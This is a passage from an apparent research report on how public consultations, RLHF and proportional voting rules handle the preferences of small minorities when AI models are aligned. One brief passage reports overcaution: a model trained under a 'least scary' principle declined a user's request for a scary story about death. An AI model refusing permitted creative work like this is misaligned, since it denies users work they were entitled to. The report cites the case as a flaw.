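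Organisers could make a small group visible by defining it in advance. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to detect groups, and that organisers can define them from people's answers to hand-picked statements. Remesh, another consultation platform, typically starts with known groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians in peacebuilding work, and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate among those groups. The organisers, rather than an algorithm, then decide which groups get a veto, but no one could list every group that makes up 5% of a country.

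Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions of the population instead of one. Each statement divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and a statement's score is its average success at winning support on both sides of these divisions. Some divisions would separate a small group from everyone else, so the group's opposition would affect the score even if nobody had identified the group. But because the score is an average, that opposition would usually lower it without reducing it to 0. In tests on data from French presidential elections and Polis conversations, their scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those from Polis's method.

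### From 95 ideas to a trained model

Huang and colleagues stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length and density. The agreement cutoff of 0.723 resulted from that choice of length, not from a decision about how much agreement was enough, so a longer constitution would have had a lower cutoff. Half of all the statements scored at least 0.70, and the average was 0.64.

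The team then merged overlapping statements into 75 principles and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, each idea counted once, however many people had submitted it. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and was unsure whether it had made the right choice. Merging helped small groups because repeated versions of a popular idea could not crowd out other ideas.

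The researchers had tagged eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial. Only one of these, on not endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles on the finished list. The other seven included protecting free speech, prioritising marginalised communities and supporting democracy. Two of the seven directly conflicted, with one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues name both as statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups.

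The list does include a principle about being accessible and flexible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked. A minority can do well under this procedure when most other people support what it needs.

Broad agreement on a principle can hide disputes about particular cases. The public's constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", which few people would object to in the abstract. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The refusal went against the preferences of people who enjoy horror stories, who may not have realised what they were voting for. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that future participants could judge specific examples of a model's behaviour.

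The two models differed only in their constitutions. During training, another model repeatedly compared two responses and chose the one that better fitted a given principle. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and later said this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts. A principle that matters mainly to a small group could easily have this problem, since ordinary prompts may seldom involve it.

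The two models performed almost identically in tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was particularly large on disability. Huang and colleagues also used OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. The public's model resembled every political group, from the very conservative to the very liberal, slightly less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Several of the principles that people could agree on were about being unbiased and objective, and a model that follows them won't sound much like any particular group.

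None of these tests measured how often a group got its way in disputed cases. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and they did not break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons.

### How few people speak for a small group

Even a better selection rule would have few votes to draw on from a very small group. A random sample of 1,000 people contains 10 members of a 1% group on average, and usually between 4 and 16. In the 2023 consultation, each of the 275 statements received an average of 139 votes, of which a 1% group would have cast one or two. If votes were spread at random, about a quarter of the statements would have received no votes from the group, so no calculation could have recovered its view of them. A 5% group would have cast about seven votes per statement, enough to estimate its opinion roughly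 but not reliably.

Polis also spreads votes unevenly across statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software is more likely to show a statement if it is new, helps to place people on the map of opinion or seems likely to build consensus. A statement that appeals only to a small group is unlikely to build consensus, so fewer people may see it after its first showings.

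Skewed participation makes the problem worse. Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery constrained so that the panel resembles the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, propose the same method for the people who compare a model's responses in RLHF. They started with 1,394 raters from several countries in PRISM, a public dataset of raters' preferences and demographic details. They set quotas to match the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

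The lottery makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Sana and colleagues used it in two ways. A "hard panel" draws 145 people and trains the model only on their comparisons. A "soft panel" keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of being drawn. Both methods stop people from gaining influence by supplying more comparisons than others.

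Sana and colleagues used the 75 principles from the 2023 consultation to judge the results. A language model wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and then ranked the competing models' answers. For the largest model they trained, with 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on all the raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's version did so 52.0% of the time.

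The gap between those two results is odd if representation matters most, because Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training objective is the average of the hard panel's objective over every panel the lottery might draw. So something else must explain much of the hard panel's lead, perhaps the particular 145 people drawn or the smaller set of comparisons, which the model saw many more times. The second-best version also used a small set, from 230 raters in PRISM selected to represent the United States. But the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the training on the two small sets, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

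Scoring models on the 75 principles is a bigger problem for anyone interested in minorities. Both opinion groups had largely accepted these principles, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring a small group's views in every dispute. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, which also makes it less clear whose values the panel represented.

Quotas secure seats for small demographic groups. A category containing 5% of the population gets seven of the 145 seats. But a category containing 1% would be due between 1.3 and 1.6 seats, a range with no whole number in it, so its quota has to be rounded. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so a panel could have the right number of young people and the right number of Muslims but no young Muslims. A minority united by its opinions may not match any quota category. A proportional share of the raters is also not the same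 as a proportional influence on the trained model's behaviour, because training merges the raters' comparisons.

### What later projects do with disagreement

OpenAI had already paid outside teams to experiment with public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* mentions one team, Inclusive.AI, that replaced the single vote with tokens people could distribute across many statements. This lets people show how strongly they feel, and a small group could gain by putting all its tokens on the few statements that matter most to it. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. A small group's apparent position would be especially unstable because it is based on a handful of votes.

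OpenAI's August 2025 survey on its Model Spec asked participants in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the main disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally.

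OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, so that process settled disagreements between the public and the document but left disagreements within the public for later. A small group could draw attention to a problem through its written explanations and might persuade a reviewer, but it had no vote or veto on the final changes and wasn't entitled to any of them. OpenAI suggested that future work could define several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting a different perspective, which might suit a minority better than a share of a single set.

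In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria for each of 986 prompts, including criteria that contradict one another. The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

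A criterion can be lost when the full set is reduced to a core version. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The core version leaves out the Islamic context and calls for a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

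By contrast, the scoring formula for the full version can give one person a lot of weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw one another's written suggestions, so each suggestion was rated only by the person who wrote it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore scores the same as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. That weight is far more than proportional, but a small group gets it only on prompts that at least one of its members saw. With about 17 participants per prompt, a 5% group would have no members on roughly 42% of the prompts, and a 1% group would have none on about 85%.

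Hitzig and colleagues tested the two versions against new rankings by 982 people. The full version agreed with the crowd's overall ordering of responses on 75% of comparisons, and the core version, which leaves out the conflicting criteria, agreed on 76%. However, a loss that fell on only a few people would barely change a measure based on the crowd's average ranking.

*Beyond Preferences*, also from January 2026, tries to build a constitution from the reasons people give. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) note that a choice between two responses can have many explanations. In one of their examples, a user writes in nonsense words and the annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies. The annotator said the shorter reply sounded dismissive, but from the choice alone one might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

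Bell and colleagues draw on such explanations and on people's general statements of what AI should value. A language model rewrites these as candidate principles, an algorithm clusters similar candidates, and the language model summarises each cluster. For the general statements, they use a form of clustering designed to keep different value groups represented, with at least three candidates in each cluster. A small group that expressed a distinct value could therefore get its own cluster.

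It might still not get a principle, because the final step ranks those clusters by how close together their members are, as a rough sign of consensus, and takes only the top few. In the published test, the constitution had ten principles, five of them from the general statements. Closeness has no fixed connection with size, so a small group could rank above a much larger one if its members worded their views alike, or get no principle if their wording varied. Guaranteeing a proportional result would require a proportional rule for the final selection, because the existing proportional step comes earlier.

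Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred this one for their own use. Bell and colleagues still regard its principles only as candidates, because the people who contributed statements had never seen or approved them. The researchers recommend that developers ask those people for approval before training a model.

Most of these methods remove disagreements from the final result. CoVal's full version keeps them, but it is a dataset, not a set of rules for a model. A 2026 proposal by Beltoft and colleagues would keep them in the constitution by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Settled provisions are those that participants agreed on through deliberation. Contested ones include the minority's wording beside the main text. Underdetermined ones deliberately leave a question open until someone uses the system in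 a particular setting, for instance because countries' laws conflict.

A group that wants a provision marked as contested has to show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable constituency rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. None of these conditions sets a minimum size, so a 1% group could meet them as easily as a 40% group. But a deliberative body decides whether to mark the provision, and in the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, at least half of its members had to agree. A small group would therefore need the majority to recognise a disagreement that the majority might prefer to call settled.

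The simulated body had 50 seats, 25 for developers and 25 for citizens drawn at random from a population of 1,000. If 50 of the 1,000 belonged to a minority, as in the running example, the chance that none of them had a seat would be about 27%. The simulation assumed that honest members recognise genuine disagreement 90% of the time, whichever side they are on. That is generous when the disagreement concerns their own values. Even with no bad actors, the body granted only 82% of genuine claims, partly because it could not keep up with its workload. When bad actors flooded it with false claims, the average share granted fell to 46%.

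A successful claim gives the minority a place in the text and creates a record, but it does not settle how the model will behave. Beltoft and colleagues argue that if the same constituency appears as the minority in version after version, anyone can see that the process has a problem. The 2023 constitution provides no such evidence, because its 75 principles do not record who objected to them or what the objectors wanted instead.

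## What training on pooled comparisons does to a minority's share

RLHF, the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences, needs no list of principles, so nobody has to decide openly whether to include a minority's view. How much influence that view has depends on how the training combines people's comparisons. In the simplest case, the reward model accurately reflects the minority's share, but the minority loses nearly all of it in the next step, when the developer trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

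### From comparisons to scores

The reward model that developers fit to annotators' choices is usually a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

As with the value vectors fitted to the Moral Machine data, the best-fitting scores are those that make people's actual choices most likely.

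When annotators disagree, this procedure works like a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. The model then ranks responses by Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. It does so because the best-fitting scores exactly reproduce each response's average win rate, and a higher win rate requires a higher score.

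A minority's favourite can win under this rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although most people rank blue first.

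A 5% minority would need far more help. Suppose the whole majority ranks the minority's favourite second, and the minority ranks the majority's favourite last. Each majority member then puts the majority's favourite one point ahead. The majority outnumbers the minority 19 to 1, so each minority member has to make up more than 19 points, which takes at least 21 responses in the pool. The make-up of the pool is partly accidental, since Halpern and colleagues point out that generated responses often include many near-copies of one answer, and that the number of copies can change the scores.

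If developers reduce split judgments to a majority verdict, minorities lose even this small chance of influence. Halpern and colleagues show that the ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins. Blue beats both other colours, so it comes first. A response that 95% of people rank first wins all its contests, however many other responses there are.

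Few annotators see any one comparison, but taking the majority verdict still gives a small group less than its proportional say. If three random annotators judge each comparison, a 5% minority outvotes the others on only 0.7% of them. With five annotators, the figure is about 0.1%.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a training method for image generators that aims to limit the "negative impact of minority samples" and make more use of reliable majority annotations. That makes sense if unusual labels are mistakes, but you can't tell from a label alone whether the annotator made a mistake or disagreed with the majority.

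Whether the loss matters also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If annotators merely extend the designers' judgment, the paper considers concerns about representation misplaced. If they supply evidence, for instance about what different people find harmful, the developer needs a varied group of annotators but not a proportional one. Proportional representation matters most if annotators have authority of their own, like a small legislature.

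### How optimisation removes the minority's share

On one disputed prompt from the running example, the 950 prefer response A and the 50 prefer response B. If the annotators are a fair sample and the developer keeps every label, 95% of the comparisons favour A. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is then ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.9. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap back into 95% and 5%, so the reward model still contains the minority's exact share.

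The loss comes in the optimisation step, where a penalty holds the system near its starting model. Halpern and colleagues give the result of doing this step perfectly. Each response's probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(β × score),

where β is the strength of the optimisation. A larger β means a weaker penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the final odds in favour of A are 19 to the power β. The table shows how often the system gives the minority's response, for minorities of three sizes.

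| Optimisation strength (β) | 1% minority | 5% minority | 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 18.7% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.28% | 31% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 million | 12% |

Over the 50 disputed cases, a 5% minority gets its way on average 2.5 times at β = 1, 0.14 times at β = 2, and practically never at β = 5.

Small groups lose much more influence under training on pooled comparisons than under preference averaging, where influence shrinks roughly in proportion to a group's size. At β = 2, a small group's share of the answers is roughly the square of its share of the population, so when a minority shrinks from 5% to 1%, its response becomes 27 times rarer. At β = 5, the group's share of the answers is roughly the fifth power of its population share.

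A weak setting doesn't reliably protect the minority either. In the table, the minority gets more than its share when β is below 1, but only because the system stays close to an evenly balanced starting model. As β approaches zero, people's votes stop mattering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues similarly object that the penalty leaves the system somewhere between the response with the highest win rate and a pretrained model that hasn't been aligned with anyone's values.

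### The pull of the starting model

Starting models are rarely balanced. In the two-response case, training multiplies the starting odds of the majority's response by 19 to the power β. If the starting model gives the minority's response 1% of the time, the trained system gives it about 0.05% of the time at β = 1. Even if the starting model matches the population, with 95% for A and 5% for B, the minority's share falls to 0.28% at β = 1, because the starting model already reflects the majority's advantage and training applies it again. To end at 5% with β = 2, the starting model would have to give the minority's response 95% of the time.

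Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse", in which the trained system virtually disregards minority preferences. They showed that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, whereas earlier researchers had often blamed the limits of a single reward model or too little data. If the starting model never gives a response, no reward can make the trained model give it. Replacing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with others from the same mathematical family doesn't help. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

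To see how unbalanced starting models are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model made one response vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, because every extra word makes an exact text less probable. That weakens the result as evidence about opinions, since a model can express the same view in many wordings and may be likely to express it even if any one wording is very improbable.

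Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for varied output. In theory, the system then gives each response with the probability that the reward model implies, whatever the starting model, so the 5% minority's preferred response would appear 5% of the time. The pure version had problems with meaningless text, so they apply it only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model and keep the usual penalty for the rest. A small minority's preferred response could easily be improbable enough to fall under the usual penalty.

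In tests, the method reduced the mismatch between the trained system and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. This measure compares the system with the reward model, not the annotators, so it would not detect any share a group had already lost in the labels.

Researchers later examined whether dropping the reward model would prevent collapse. Nash learning from human feedback trains a system so that no rival system's responses would beat its own in head-to-head comparisons. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, with no penalty, such a system varies its responses if and only if no single response is preferred by a majority to each of the others. They also show that such a response becomes unlikely to exist as the number of responses grows, and conclude that Nash learning can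 preserve minority preferences.

Their calculation assumes that each annotator's ranking is an independent random draw from a common pattern. In the running example the majority votes as a bloc, so its favourite beats every alternative and Nash learning always produces it. Kim and colleagues prove that neither Nash learning nor RLHF without a penalty can guarantee any PPA level above 0. They add that it isn't always possible to work out each group's size from comparisons alone.

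Varied responses needn't be proportional to group sizes either. Suppose 48% of people rank three responses R, B, G, another 47% rank them G, R, B, and 5% rank them B, G, R. Each response loses head-to-head to one of the others, so Nash learning mixes them, with 6% for R, 4% for B and 90% for G. The smallest group's favourite gets close to its proportional share, but the favourite of the 48% group gets only 6%.

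### When RLHF matches a randomly chosen annotator

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) seems to contradict all this. It proves that a model trained on pooled comparisons can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. If the annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each person is equally likely to label any question, this is random dictatorship, in which a 5% minority decides 5% of the disputes.

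The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting model delivers the same average amount of each response feature, such as humour, as the annotators' own choices would. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of these features, so two systems that deliver the same average amounts leave everyone equally well off on average.

The equivalence depends on several conditions:

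- People's preferences and the reward model must use the same fixed features. Training a language model can change its internal features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their guarantees are then only approximate.
- The mix of questions must be the same in training and in use.
- The fit must reach its optimum without any extra penalty on large weights.
- The system must answer with exactly the probabilities that the reward model predicts. In the formula above, that means β = 1 and an evenly balanced starting model.

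The two-response calculation also gave the minority 5% under the last condition, so the results are consistent. Preference collapse comes from further optimisation, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a system before that step.

Equal welfare also doesn't mean winning the same disputes. In the satire example, 95% of people care only about humour and 5% only about respect. If the differences between drafts are equally large and spread evenly in every direction, and annotators always pick the draft they prefer, the result of Wojtowicz and colleagues implies that the fitted reward model weighs humour and respect 19 to 1, as preference averaging does. The table compares this model with one that can score every draft separately.

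| Optimisation strength (β) | Disputes the minority wins if the model scores each draft separately | Disputes it wins if the model has only two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 5.6% |
| 5 | practically 0% | 3.7% |
| No limit | 0% | 3.3% |

At β = 1, the two-weight model gives the minority almost twice its share of disputes. But the model is also uncertain, and on about 6% of undisputed questions it picks the draft nobody wants. These errors cancel the benefit of the minority's extra wins, so its expected welfare is the same as under a random draw. As β rises, the errors disappear and the minority's wins fall towards 3.3%, the share it gets from preference averaging. A model that scores each draft separately can learn the majority's verdict on every question, in which case the minority wins no disputes. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for a small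 minority when the developer optimises hard.

Further optimisation multiplies every gap between scores, so the system's answers no longer match the annotators' choices on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this helps people whose preferences point the same way as the model's and harms those whose preferences oppose it. They use a scale where 1 means every question goes a group's way, −1 means every question goes against it, and 0 is what random choices would give it. The score of a 5% minority at 90° to the majority barely changes, from 0.050 to 0.053, while that of a 5% minority at 150° falls from −0.77 to −0.85.

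Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators who had compared language models' responses, then calculated how each person would fare. Under RLHF, some would be worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Some would also be worse off than that under random dictatorship, which is a proportional rule, so proportionality doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

The random-annotator result also implies that people can gain influence by exaggerating how sure they are. When annotators answer somewhat inconsistently, those who answer more decisively have more influence. The gain is limited, because someone who always picks the same side counts as only one full vote. A minority whose members waver still gets less than its share.

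### Whose values survive in experiments

Few experiments measure how often a trained model gives a minority's preferred answer. One of the closest, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the system directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The paper tracked the "reward margin", which is positive when training has moved the model towards the preferred response in a pair. The margins rose for the majority's preferences but were negative and kept falling for the minority's.

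This confirms the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. If two groups rank the same two responses in opposite orders, one group's margin is the negative of the other's. So a model that went from an even split to a proportional split of 95% and 5% would also show an increasingly negative margin for the minority.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a larger study by Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, varied whose feedback went into the training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters,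 on ratings from different groups.

A group's feedback changes how a model behaves when the model is trained only on that group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White rather than Black participants' ratings made a similar difference. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

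Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, produced those scores, and human experts agreed with it 85% of the time. The scores don't show whether a group was happier with the model trained on its own ratings. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so their idea of emotional awareness may have differed from the one GPT-4o-mini applied. Ali and colleagues also used equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, so the study can't show what happens when one group is small.

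They did test what happens when developers discard disagreement. The table shows how much each way of combining the ratings reduced toxicity, compared with a model without that training.

| How the developer combines ratings of the same response | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Use the average | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
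| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data probably matters too, since keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response, and unanimous cases are rare. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per response, did almost as well as keeping them all, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. An average still reflects a dissenter's strong objection, which a majority verdict drops. Lower toxicity benefits users in general, though, and doesn't measure any group's share.

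*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) varied the minority's size in a simulation where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. It used max-min training, which fits a separate reward model to each group and then improves results for whichever group is worst off. Even with this method, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. As its share fell further below that level, the minority's results got worse.

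The minority did badly because its own reward model had too little data. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a bound on the error in estimating a group's preferences. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies, so if everyone contributes equally, it is about 4.4 times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 950. They propose learning shared features from everyone's data and using each group's own data only to learn the weights it puts on those features. In their tests, this raised win rates by up to 20% over max-min training.

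*PAFO* (2026) addresses the same concern, that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Its method trains on everyone's data first and then continues on the minority's alone. Both approaches require group labels during training, and neither can learn a preference that the minority's own comparisons don't reveal.

The way developers assign annotators makes that harder. *NUTMEG* (2025) tested a method for recovering each group's opinions from labels that also contain spam. In simulations with minorities of 10% to 50% and 3 to 15 annotators per item, the method needed more annotators per item to estimate smaller groups' opinions well. If three annotators are chosen at random for each item, none of a 5% group's members label 86% of the items.

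## What proportional-representation theorems guarantee a small group

Preference averaging and RLHF can both leave a small group with less than its share, and several of the remedies so far work only if someone has identified the group first. Voting theorists have designed more general rules that don't require anyone to list the groups in advance. These rules are proven to give a proportional share of the outcomes to every large enough group whose members agree with each other.

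However, these guarantees count every outcome a group likes, including those everybody likes. A 5% minority can therefore receive everything the theorems guarantee it and still lose every dispute.

### Choosing items for a list

The theory began with committee elections, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and a rule then elects k of them. The candidates could equally be principles for a constitution.

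The simplest rule elects the k candidates with the most approvals. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with three seats in which five voters approve a, b and c, and four voters approve only d. The rule elects a, b and c, so four of the nine voters get no candidate they approve.

In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a minimum standard called justified representation (JR). If n voters fill k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. Under JR, if at least n/k voters approve the same candidate, the committee must include someone approved by at least one of those voters.

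JR promises a large group no more than it promises a small one. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 of 100 voters approve a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. With three seats, a committee of a, c and d satisfies JR. Two stronger axioms let the promise grow with the group. Both apply to any group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who have at least ℓ approved candidates in common:

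- **Proportional justified representation (PJR)** requires at least ℓ elected candidates who each have the approval of someone in the group.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR)** requires at least one person in the group to approve at least ℓ elected candidates.

PJR can be a weak guarantee when the members of a group also have separate favourites. Peters and Skowron (2019) describe such a case in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*. In a version with 20 voters and 20 seats, every voter approves the same 20 candidates plus one personal favourite. Electing the 20 personal favourites satisfies PJR, although each voter then approves only one committee member and would have approved all 20 if the shared candidates had been elected. EJR rules out that outcome. In the running example, everyone in a group gives the same answers, so the two axioms guarantee the same thing.

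### From lists to sequences of decisions

A list of questions for an AI system differs from a committee because each question needs exactly one answer. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, March 2025 version) adapts the axioms to this case. In each round, voters approve one or more of the possible answers, and the rule picks one. A group "agrees" in a round if there is an answer that all its members approve. If a group of s people out of n agrees in m rounds, PJR and EJR guarantee it s × m/n decisions, rounded down. Weak versions of both axioms give guarantees only to groups that agree in every round.

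The table shows what groups of three sizes can claim in a population of 1,000.

| What people are deciding | Claim of 10 people (1%) | Claim of 50 people (5%) | Claim of 100 people (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, with the group agreed on all of them | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 questions, with the group agreed on 40 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 questions, with the group agreed on 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A list of 95 principles | 0 | 4 | 9 |
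| A list of 40 principles | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A list of 15 principles | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Small groups lose the most from rounding. The 5% group's exact share would be 4.75 of the 95 principles and 0.75 of the 15. Rounding down removes 0.75 of a principle in both cases, which is about a sixth of the group's share of the longer list and all of its share of the shorter one.

A developer can't solve this in general by lowering the threshold. Chandak, Goel and Peters prove that if PJR's size requirement falls even slightly, there are cases in which no sequence of decisions satisfies every group's claim. Adding more decisions does help, because each claim then requires fewer people. With 1,000 decisions, a single person in a population of 1,000 would have a claim to one of them.

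A recent proposal, simulation-augmented generation, uses very short lists instead. A language model consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a system that selects about ten people for each question from a pool of perhaps 1,000. They use a criterion related to PJR to make the selection representative. With ten places, a group needs 100 members in the pool to be guaranteed one, so a 5% minority is not guaranteed a place on any question. It would be guaranteed one if the system consulted 20 people.

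### How the three main rules work

Thorvald Thiele proposed Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) in 1895. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first winning candidate they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. PAV elects the committee with the highest total. Another win adds fewer points for voters who already have many, so groups with few wins get some priority.

Suppose a majority of 950 people and a minority of 50 approve entirely separate candidates for 100 seats. PAV gives the majority 95 seats and the minority 5. The majority's 95th seat and the minority's fifth each add 10 points to the PAV score (950/95 and 50/5). A sixth minority seat would add only 8.3 points, less than the 10 lost by taking a seat from the majority.

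Finding the best committee under PAV is computationally hard, and the obvious shortcut, which picks the best candidate, adjusts everyone's weights and repeats, can fail small groups. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 1,199 voters and ten seats in which it elects nobody approved by a united group of 120, which is just large enough to deserve a seat. For sequences of decisions, a safer shortcut starts from any set of answers and changes one answer at a time until no change would raise the total score by more than a small amount. Chandak, Goel and Peters prove that this method satisfies the same axioms as PAV.

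Under Edvard Phragmén's 1894 rule, every voter earns virtual money at the same steady rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters together have enough to pay a fixed price, they buy that candidate and their balances return to zero. Sequential Phragmén, the version for sequences of decisions, uses loads instead of money. Each decision adds a total load of 1 to people who approve the chosen answer, spread so that the highest accumulated load among them is as low as possible. The answer that keeps this highest load lowest wins. People who have won little have low loads, which improves the chances of the answers they support.

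Peters and Skowron introduced the third rule, now called the Method of Equal Shares. In a sequence of T decisions among n voters, each voter starts with a budget of 1 unit, and each decision costs n/T. The winning answer is the one whose supporters can cover the cost with the smallest maximum payment per person. Once no answer's supporters can cover its cost, a fallback rule settles the remaining decisions.

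The next table combines the results of Peters and Skowron for lists with those of Chandak, Goel and Peters for sequences.

| Rule | PJR for lists | EJR for lists | PJR for sequences | Weak EJR for sequences | EJR for sequences | What the rule needs to know in advance about a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every question and every vote |
| Sequential Phragmén | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
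| Equal Shares | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | The number of questions |

Equal Shares fails PJR for sequences because a group can have money left after the questions it cares about have been decided. In one example, three voters face six rounds, and each decision costs half a unit. The first voter wants answer a in the first three rounds and approves nothing after that. The other two want b throughout. The pair wins the first four rounds because they can split the cost, while the first voter would have to pay it alone. The pair then runs out of money, but the first voter, who still has a full budget, approves nothing in the remaining rounds. PJR would have given that voter one of the first three rounds.

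Chandak, Goel and Peters report a proof by Elkind and colleagues that no rule, including Equal Shares, can satisfy EJR if it has to decide each round before seeing later votes.

### How agreement uses up the guarantee

Under all of these axioms, a decision counts towards a group's claim if its members approve it, even if nobody opposed it. In the running example, the minority has a claim to 5 of the 100 decisions, and it already gets 50 from the undisputed questions. The majority can therefore win all 50 disputes without violating any of the axioms. With two uniform groups, the guarantee helps the minority only if the groups agree on a smaller fraction of questions than the minority's share of the population, which for a 5% minority means fewer than 5 questions in 100.

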